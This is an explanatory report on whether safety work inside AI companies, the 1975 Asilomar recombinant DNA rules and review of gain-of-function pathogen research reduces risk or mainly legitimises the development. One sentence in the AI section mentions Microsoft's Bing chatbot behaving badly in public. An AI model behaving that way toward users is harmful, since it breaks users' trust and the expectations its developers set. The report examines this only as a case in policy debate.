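# Does safety work inside dangerous technology development reduce risk or legitimise the development?

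## What do the two sides disagree about?

Organisations that build a hazardous technology usually also employ people to make it safer. A researcher who takes such a job may prevent accidents, but may also help the organisation continue work it ought to slow down or stop, because a project with a good safety team is easier to defend and to staff. Biologists have argued over this since they learned to splice genes in the 1970s. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the most capable systems also employ many of the people trying to make those systems safe.

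One researcher wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* after accepting an offer to join the safety team of a leading AI company. The reasons for joining were access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, and a short path from research results to systems that people use. The reasons against were the chance that the company would use the work for public relations, and unease about helping an organisation whose product might threaten human survival.

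Some people who take these jobs and some who leave them agree that the danger is grave but disagree about what one person should do about it. Three people who have worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are examples. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger, who was still an employee when he wrote this, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, as the Greek outlet Insider.gr reported in *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expressed a similar view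 of the odds in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the post that announced his new job at the company. Coxon is an imperfect counterpart to the other two because he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, and not on safety.

### The terms

In this report, safety work means research, engineering, testing or rule-making intended to reduce the harm a technology may do rather than to make it more powerful. The work is inside when the project developing the technology employs or funds the people who do it, or has built their role into its own structure, and outside when they are independent of the project. For example, a virologist on a laboratory's own biosafety committee and a university group that depends on an AI company's grants are inside, while a government inspector is outside.

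Legitimising an activity means getting the public, officials or possible recruits to accept it, whether or not it deserves acceptance. Acceptance can be measured by polling or by counting job applications. Whether an activity deserves acceptance depends on how dangerous it is, what good it does and whether the people exposed to the risk have had a say. If a safety programme makes a dangerous laboratory safe and the neighbours stop objecting, the programme has legitimised the laboratory, but nobody has grounds for complaint. The claim that safety work legitimises development is therefore an objection only when acceptance rises more than the safety gain warrants.

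### What the critics claim

The case against safety work inside dangerous technology development combines four claims, about trust, speed, risk-taking and complicity. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

The claim about trust is that safety work wins a project more confidence than it has earned. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the false sense of security problem, and they describe three ways it could arise:

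- The people who decide on a release may overrate the safety of a particular system.
- A method may work well on present systems and fail on more capable ones, so that society relaxes too early.
- A company may do work mainly to look careful, which critics call safetywashing.

Guest and colleagues' example of relaxing too early is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public. Microsoft could probably have prevented this with known methods, but they suggest the world may have been better off because it did not, since the episode alerted people to the problem and did little harm. That is a guess about public opinion, but it makes the objection clear, which is that safety work can do harm by succeeding. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, adds that looking serious about safety helps companies to recruit, lobby and sell. Carlsmith, who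 is on the other side, concedes that his own move may promote "wrongful amounts of trust" in Anthropic.

Safety work may also speed up development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This teaches models to decline harmful requests, but it also makes them better at ordinary tasks such as summarising, so more customers pay for them and the company has more money to train the next one. Guest and colleagues think this is a real concern. They are less worried that safety researchers will accidentally discover ideas for more powerful systems, because so many other people are already looking for such ideas.

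The claim about risk-taking doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. A company will not release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, since the catastrophe would hurt the company too. If its safety team makes the system moderately safe, release may become worthwhile for the company, which collects the profit and bears only part of the possible harm, while it is still bad for everyone else in expectation. Guest and colleagues call this range of moderate safety a dangerous valley. With enough further safety work, release becomes good for both the company and everyone else. This mechanism is called risk compensation, which means taking more risk in response to a measure that makes each risky act safer.

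A different kind of claim is that people who do safety work are complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that is mainly someone else's. This can be true even if their work does only good, so counting accidents could not settle it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* allows that one may reasonably feel bad about working for a company that builds such a technology "even if your role promotes safety". Carlsmith likewise separates the effects of joining a harmful institution from whether joining is permissible. His intuition is that for some people he knows, joining is both useful and right, though he does not try to prove it. The philosopher Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist offered work on chemical and biological weapons, depends on the same distinction.

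Safety work can legitimise a dangerous technology without advancing its development, or the reverse. A safety team that achieves nothing will not speed up development, but its existence may still reassure a minister. A biosafety engineer unknown to the public wins no public trust, but her better containment may lead the laboratory to run experiments it would otherwise have avoided.

### What the defenders claim

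The simplest defence of safety work is that it prevents harm directly. *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and wrote one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If such a defence stops an attacker, the benefit is real whatever the public thinks of the company. Sharma resigned in February 2026, writing that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). His letter gave few specifics, so it is hard to know how the pressure affected the work.

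Defenders also say that development would continue anyway. Carlsmith does not think that the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, justify the present risk of building it. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it regardless. The general claim, called replaceability, is that if one person refuses a job or one group stops a project, another will take it up with much the same result. People conflate two versions of this claim. A company says that if it stopped, its rivals would go on. An employee says that if she refused, the company would hire someone else and go on. Either version could be true without the other. Coxon's resignation thread challenged the attitude behind both. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, reported that he asked fellow researchers whether they should keep their heads down and tell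 themselves that it is happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

The two sides also disagree about how much insiders can learn and whether they can stop dangerous work. The claim that they learn more is plausible. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points to stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators inside the companies. Carlsmith expects to learn a great deal even if he does not stay. The claim that insiders can stop dangerous work needs actual cases to support it, and the record is mixed. 80,000 Hours advises readers not to make influence over a company's culture a big reason for joining. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in spring 2024 after pressing their concerns from within and losing confidence in its leaders. *Reasons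 for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that employees do have power, but in its example, staff support kept Sam Altman in charge of OpenAI in 2023 after the board, which was meant to check him as chief executive, tried to remove him.

### Compared with what?

Apart from those about complicity, all these claims are causal, so assessing them means asking what would have happened without the person, rule or research in question. The answer depends on which of these one removes. Carlsmith imagines the AI industry without Anthropic and likes it less, but cautions that one must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He considers his own job separately, and argues that it could do good even if the company did harm overall.

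The natural way to judge the effect of taking a single job is to compare the person who takes it with the next candidate. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that if a worried researcher doesn't take a job at an AI company, a less worried one will. The post itself is less sure, and says the next best hire may or may not be much worse. 80,000 Hours thinks the effect of replacing one hire with another is usually too hard to model to carry much weight.

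People on both sides have to apply their chosen comparison evenly. A defender who holds that development would go ahead anyway must ask whether the safety work would too. Guest and colleagues raise this question about public funding, because a grant for alignment research that also makes products more useful may only replace work that companies would have paid for themselves. If both the development and the safety work would have happened regardless, a safety job does neither good nor harm. Critics likewise cannot show that a safety team sped a company up just by showing that the company has one and moves fast.

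Refusal also has effects, and they are no easier to isolate. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon left. But heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the same few days, so nobody can say how much of the surge he caused.

An absence of disasters is weak evidence about whether safety work reduces risk, though both sides are tempted to cite the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology carries a 5% chance of disaster each year. The probability of ten years without a disaster is about 60% if safety work does nothing, and about 78% if it halves the yearly chance. Ten such years are therefore only 1.3 times as likely if the safety work succeeded, and should move someone from even odds to about 56 to 44 in favour of its having worked. If the yearly chance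 was 1% to begin with, and safety work would again halve it, the same record should move them only to about 51 to 49. Critics who say that the fears were always exaggerated, or that the real danger lies in more powerful systems still to come, can explain the record just as well. A disaster would not settle the argument either, because defenders could say that it would have come sooner or been worse without the safety work.

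### A break-even rule

Suppose both sides are partly right, so that safety work makes each project less dangerous but also leads to more projects. Simple arithmetic gives the number of extra projects that would cancel the gain. The numbers in this illustration don't describe any real technology.

Let there be N projects, each with a probability p of causing a disaster. The expected number of disasters is Np. Safety work cuts the risk of each project by a share s and raises the number of projects by a share g. The expected number becomes N(1+g) × p(1−s). This is lower than before only if

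(1+g)(1−s) < 1, that is, if g < s/(1−s).

| Cut in risk per project (s) | Growth in projects that cancels it (g) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

If 100 projects each carry a 1% risk of disaster, one disaster is expected. If safety work halves the risk and the number of projects grows to 150, the expected number of disasters falls to 0.75. If the number of projects grows to 250, it rises to 1.25. The larger the safety gain, the more growth it can offset. A single employee has a tiny effect on both risk and growth, so the test for her is roughly whether she lowers the risk of each project by a larger percentage than she raises the number of projects. Only growth caused by the safety work counts towards g, so the result depends heavily on which projects would have gone ahead anyway, which the two sides dispute.

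Under the same rule, misplaced trust is dangerous because growth responds to the safety gain people believe in, even if the actual gain is smaller. If developers think the risk per project has halved and start 60% more projects, they expect disasters to fall by a fifth (1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8). If the risk actually fell by only 20%, disasters rise by 28% (1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28).

The rule ignores how severe a disaster is, when it happens, and what benefits the technology brings. It counts a leak that infects one technician and a leak that starts a pandemic as one disaster each, so it misses the case where safety work makes small accidents rarer but encourages projects whose failures would be far larger. A disaster that comes ten years later also leaves ten more years to prepare. This is the main reason 80,000 Hours gives against work that speeds AI up, though it also mentions that a delay now could make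 later progress faster and harder to manage. Finally, the rule treats a project that never starts as pure gain, even if it would have produced a vaccine.

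## Did the Asilomar rules make genetic engineering safer, or only more acceptable?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another. They could put the product, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which then copied it every time it divided. Researchers in the field proposed the first safety rules for the technique in 1975, at a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, opened a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 by describing three rival accounts of the conference. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of research, and others as a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape oversight.

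### The halt and the conference

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and after consulting other colleagues Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs these events from archives and interviews. He was also involved, because he issued the rules that followed as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research.

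By 1973 other laboratories had found an easier way to splice DNA, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy gave the task to Berg. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other hosts. The halt was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop such molecules from spreading. The signatories conceded that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile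 research.

Many scientists protested the halt, but all of them kept to it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for the halt since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file nothing until the end. The lawyer Harold Green wrote in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five nonscientists invited, evidently not counting the press. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with appropriate safeguards. Shortly before lunch they approved a provisional statement, with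 four or five people against. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was one of the opponents. He had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the halt to end without sweeping restrictions. Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

The next day, NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH replaced these rules with its own guidelines in June 1976. The Asilomar statement would have allowed research under less strict conditions than those guidelines, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

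### How the rules worked

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that researchers estimate the risk of each kind of experiment and match the containment to it. Since nobody knew the risks, it recommended that the standards start high and change as knowledge improved.

The source of the DNA largely determined the class. DNA from warm-blooded animals, for example, might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A researcher copying random pieces of monkey DNA therefore needed weakened bacteria and a laboratory equipped for moderate risk. A researcher could copy random pieces of frog DNA in a laboratory equipped for low risk, but only with the safest bacteria available.

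NIH kept this principle and set out two series of barriers. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) describes the three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Biological containment means using organisms that can barely survive outside the laboratory.

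| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The standard practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Work through glove ports in airtight cabinets, with further barriers around them |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the gut, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA |
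| EK2 | A version of the strain or carrier altered to survive very poorly outside the laboratory, as laboratory tests confirm |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* required a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, so that one barrier might hold if the other failed. If a technician spilled a culture of EK2 bacteria, for instance, sunlight or bile might kill them, or they might die for lack of a nutrient that is scarce in nature. By January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, and nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

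Some experiments remained off limits at any level of containment. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, copy the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or release an engineered organism into the environment. They also needed a special exception to grow more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product.

NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. The first version applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose the guidelines on the researchers they funded, but the guidelines never became law and did not bind private companies.

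### Cambridge, Congress and the relaxation

The public argument grew after Asilomar. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, draft laws and attempts to get the courts to ban the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a review board studied the research. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and Talbot notes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they began. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977.

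Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year. The committee that coordinated policy among federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to private industry. But legislators disagreed over the provisions, and no bill reached the floor of the House or Senate. Several towns and two states made the guidelines mandatory. From 1980, companies could voluntarily register their experiments with NIH, and many submitted information about their work.

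Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less worried. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978, NIH generally lowered the containment required for experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. It then revised the rules about every three months, mostly to relax them.

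The 1978 revision also gave outsiders a larger role. NIH expanded its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's biosafety committee now had to include two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

### The case that the rules bought acceptance

The historian Susan Wright is the best-known critic of this process. Her *Molecular Politics* studies American and British policy from 1972 to 1982 as a struggle among interest groups for control of a powerful technology, and she titled a later essay *Legitimating Genetic Engineering*. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the governance of science, has made related criticisms. *CRISPR Democracy*, which he co-wrote for *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls Asilomar a poor model for governing gene editing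 and argues for more inclusive deliberation.

According to this critique, the scientists defined the problem as keeping organisms inside laboratories, which they were better qualified to do than anyone else. They left out questions on which other people had just as much right to speak, such as who would profit, whether armies would use the technique and whether to go ahead at all. By solving the problem they had chosen, they kept control of the field and prevented legislation.

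The omissions are well documented. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified crops, approvingly quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Cobb (2025), a biologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that weapons did not come up because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. In fact the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret bioweapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. Cobb also writes that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the conference, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the 1974 letter. Cobb thinks that if news of the application had come out, self-regulation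 would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

The activist group Science for the People did raise the question of whether to proceed, in an open letter to the conference. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, wanted the halt to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it.

There is also good evidence that fear of outside control influenced the outcome. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at Asilomar, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the legal experts warned the scientists to take the lead in being careful, or people who knew less about the field and cared less about the scientists' enthusiasm for it would step in. Fredrickson reports that the lawyers' talks made the scientists more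 determined to close ranks. Cobb also thinks the scientists accepted reform because they feared harsher federal regulation.

### The case that the rules were real precautions

Defenders point out that the scientists stopped before anyone had come to harm and accepted serious restrictions when they resumed. One working group at Asilomar wanted all experiments on random fragments of DNA from higher organisms done under the strictest containment, which few laboratories had. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. The blog essay *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) describes the 1975 statement as a promise that the scientists made to bind themselves and that NIH could therefore turn into rules for the whole field.

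Defenders also say that NIH relaxed the rules because the evidence changed. Researchers ran some early tests to see whether K-12 or its carriers could spread foreign DNA after an accident. One common carrier was lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*. In one test that Singer describes, a subject swallowed about a hundred billion lambda particles, and none turned up in the faeces. Stomach acid probably destroys the virus, and most *E. coli* in the gut resist it anyway.

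Other tests concerned plasmids, small loops of DNA that also served as carriers. The approved plasmids could not transfer themselves between bacteria. One could escape from K-12 only if another bacterium gave K-12 a second plasmid that was capable of transfer, and the approved plasmid then moved into a third bacterium. Experimenters looked for this sequence under laboratory conditions designed to resemble nature and usually could not detect it.

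These results suggested that K-12 was a sensible host, but they did not show that every gene put into it would be harmless. The lambda test used the carrier alone, and a single negative result cannot rule out rare events. The Falmouth consensus covered only K-12, so scientists held separate meetings on viruses and plant pathogens before the 1978 revision. Talbot says NIH-funded experiments supported some of the later changes, but NIH did not publish a plan for a full risk-assessment programme until 1979, after the first large relaxation of the rules.

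Some of the reassuring evidence was available before the rules existed. At Asilomar, two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for participants to reflect on them properly. This gives some support to the scientists who thought the exercise was a needless disruption.

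### Which facts tell the two readings apart?

Much of this history is consistent with both views. Scientists would have paused, conferred and adopted containment rules whether they feared an epidemic or action by Congress. If the hazard was low, an honest regulator would have relaxed the rules as the evidence came in, but so would one who only wanted to calm the public. Even the evidence about motives does not settle much, because a safety cabinet works just as well if a laboratory installed it for political reasons.

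The strictness of the rules is evidence against the view that they served only to make the research acceptable. NIH required more than the Asilomar statement had, and waited 18 months after the Falmouth workshop before it first relaxed the rules substantially. NIH faced hostile hearings and had its own reasons to look strict, but the rules still burdened researchers who had to find high-containment laboratories.

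The public's first reaction is also a problem for the critics' argument. If the scientists hoped to reassure people by announcing a hazard and then managing it, they failed for several years. Acceptance came later, and the rules contributed to it in Cambridge, where the residents on the review board could have recommended a ban but instead approved the research on roughly NIH's terms. The guidelines legitimised the research there, in the neutral sense of the word. But the board heard long testimony and added restrictions of its own, so it is hard to argue that the guidelines fooled its members.

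The critics' best evidence is that the rules bound universities that depended on federal grants but were voluntary for companies. The Asilomar organisers had warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale. Having guidelines in place may have made a law seem less urgent, but this gap doesn't show that the scientists prevented one. Federal officials asked for legislation, and Congress could not agree on it. Nobody can say what Congress would have done in 1977 without the guidelines.

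Later reports took up some of the neglected questions. NIH examined patents in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). A presidential commission addressed the ethics of engineering human beings in *Splicing Life* (1982), although its legislative mandate did not include the subject. By then researchers had bacteria making insulin and human growth hormone, so it was late to ask whether the technology should go ahead.

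It is harder to say how much safer the rules made the work. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. Fredrickson argues that neither this record nor the technique's benefits should count in judging the conference, because nobody knew about them in 1975. That is a fair way to judge the decision, but the later record still matters in judging what the rules achieved. If K-12 was harmless all along, containing it prevented little harm.

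The break-even rule from the previous section gives the same result. When the chance of disaster per project is close to zero, it hardly matters how much the rules reduce that chance or how many projects they encourage. The Asilomar organisers expected weakened organisms to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". If the hazard had been real and these organisms had cut the risk per project by a factor of a thousand, the number of projects would have had to grow a thousandfold to cancel the gain. The field did grow from a handful of laboratories to thousands, so growth on that scale is conceivable, but the rules may not have caused it.

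On this evidence, the rules were a reasonable precaution against a danger that turned out to be small. Their effect on acceptance is easier to see than any harm they prevented. The case is also a poor guide to work on organisms already known to be dangerous, because the 1976 guidelines prohibited most such experiments.

### What the anniversary meeting made of it

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers tried to correct the omissions of 1975 by putting biological weapons on the agenda and inviting social scientists, activists, members of Indigenous groups and many young researchers. Participants produced 27 "entreaties" instead of one statement, and each needed the support of only about 10% of them to be made public. Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt analysed the entreaties in a 2026 journal article, sorting them into six groups without forcing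 a consensus.

Making Science Public argues that the broader meeting produced a weaker kind of commitment. The scientists of 1975 said what they would refrain from doing, while the broader meeting's entreaties were for other people to act, which left regulators with no promise to turn into a rule. But the 1975 scientists had an easier job. Cobb notes that they had one limited aim, which they could settle by a vote. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told NPR that very few people did such work at the time, so experts could keep it more or less under control. He doubts that such a meeting could happen again now that the tools are cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide.

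The 2025 meeting also had gaps. Cobb reports that participants did not discuss modifying human embryos and hardly discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though the organisers had raised the subject.

The participants also discussed AI, mainly as a tool that could speed up both useful and harmful biology. Cobb, who compares AI directly with genetic engineering, rejects the idea that any technology is inevitable, since people choose what to fund. He thinks people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality. With AI, he argues, large financial interests are already involved, so little regulation is likely until the harms become overwhelming. The history of recombinant DNA supports him only in part, because its inventors had applied for a patent before the Asilomar conference began, and Congress failed to extend the safety rules to industry even while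 the industry was young.

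## Does official review of dangerous pathogen research restrain it or license it?

Biologists who study a dangerous virus sometimes make it more dangerous so they can learn which natural changes to fear. This counts as safety work because it is meant to prepare for epidemics, but it can also create the threat it is supposed to guard against. The Asilomar rules mostly dealt with weakened gut bacteria, whereas some of the viruses used in this research have already killed people.

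US policy uses two overlapping terms for dangerous pathogen research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin, but in this debate the term means making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent (more likely to cause severe disease). Dual-use research of concern is life-science research done for good ends whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. An enhanced virus is dangerous because it might escape from its laboratory, whereas dangerous information can spread through publication alone.

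### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The altered viruses were less deadly than natural H5N1, though nobody could be sure how they would behave in people.

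The researchers defended the work as preparation for a pandemic. It showed that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals, which gave governments a reason to take the virus seriously. Health agencies could look for the same genetic changes in infected birds, and vaccine developers could start early. NIH had funded both teams. Its director at the time, Francis Collins, later argued that such studies help officials judge the pandemic potential of new viruses, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

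The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government but has no power to censor, saw the two papers before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met at the end of March to review revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers less alarming and more useful for surveillance. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce this result.

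Both papers appeared in full by June. Whether or not the reversal was right, the board reviewed the research too late to prevent much, because the viruses already existed and the only decision left was how much to publish. Later rules therefore required review before funding.

### How large are the risks and benefits?

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who works on biosecurity, estimated the risk that a laboratory working with transmissible flu would start a pandemic. Staff infections in US high-containment laboratories had occurred at a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu would spread out of control, which they put between 5% and 60%. This gave a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a year of such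 work, or about 1% to 10% over a hundred laboratory-years. Because a flu pandemic could kill a large share of those infected, they put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier answered that his laboratory should not be compared with the average one, because it had extra physical barriers, vaccinated staff, and plans for treating and isolating anyone exposed. He calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in tens of billions of years. No accident record could support a figure like that, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently and that he overlooked nothing. But Lipsitch and Inglesby also started from little evidence: four infections, all with other pathogens. The two estimates differ by many orders of magnitude mainly because the two sides disagree about whether to judge a well-run laboratory by its design or by the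 record of laboratories in general.

The benefits are also hard to measure. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. It concluded that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease. It found a broad consensus that the research could pose risks, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO had been more confident three years earlier, when its *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) credited research that enhances pathogens with having led to influenza vaccines.

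Critics add that a risky experiment should be judged against the next best alternative. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, an epidemiologist at Yale, argued that scientists could learn much of the same information from isolated viral proteins, or from strains that cannot start a pandemic, and could spend the money saved on better vaccines. They also doubted that lists of worrying mutations would help surveillance much, because few countries sequence bird viruses quickly enough and the same mutation can have different effects in another strain. Defenders reply that transmissibility depends on many traits, so it can only be tested with a whole virus in a live animal. They also point out that similar changes occur in nature without any containment. According to GAO, a natural mutation let an H5N1 strain pass directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997.

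In July 2014 scientists organised on both sides. Lipsitch's Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to work on potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, held that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. One of its founders, the virologist Paul Duprex, argued that the recent lapses at federal laboratories were exceptions to a good record, and that the right response was to improve safety rather than close down experiments. Kawaoka joined this group, and Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, signed both groups' statements.

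Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries more about the spread of information than about laboratory leaks. He argues that once a journal has published the genetic sequence of a virus that could start a pandemic, anyone with the right training and access to made-to-order DNA might build it. He therefore opposes even some efforts to identify which natural viruses could cause pandemics. On this view, biosafety reviewers assess the wrong hazard, because publishing the results of even a perfectly contained experiment may be dangerous.

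Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, wrote an ethical analysis for the advisory board in 2016. He treated acceptability as a matter of degree. A study is easier to justify if its question is very important to public health, if no safer method would answer it, and if its likely benefits are large compared with the risks that remain after precautions. It also matters who bears those risks, who will get the resulting vaccines, whether the decision went through a democratic process, and how far other countries accept it. Reviewers who applied this test would sometimes refuse an experiment that a review of containment alone would approve, because a safer experiment could answer the same question.

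### From a voluntary halt to a federal ban

| Measure | Who decides | What triggers it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt, 2012–13 | Flu researchers themselves | Experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Work by the laboratories that join |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | The funding agency, whose head may grant exceptions | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | New federal money and work under contract; grant holders pause voluntarily |
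| Framework of December 2017 | The funding agency, after advice from its parent department | Proposals likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Funding by the health department |
| Policy of May 2024 | The funding agency, after review by the institution and, for the riskiest work, by a federal department | Listed agents combined with listed kinds of experiment, or enhancement of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Federal funding |
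| Executive order of May 2025 | Funding agencies, under White House guidance | Any of seven outcomes, such as greater virulence, that could seriously harm society | Federal funding, including current grants |
| Policy of July 2026 | The funding agency, after review by the institution and a single federal body | The same kind of outcomes, for any pathogen | Federal funding, with a ban on the most dangerous class |

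Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced the first halt in January 2012. They promised to pause for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to search their own grants for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. This instruction was the first federal policy on dual-use research of concern.

The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing them dead, and researchers had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. The U.S. Government (2014) said the pause would end when officials had adopted a policy to guide future funding. They expected this to take 12 months, but it took 38. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project from the pause by determining in writing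 that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

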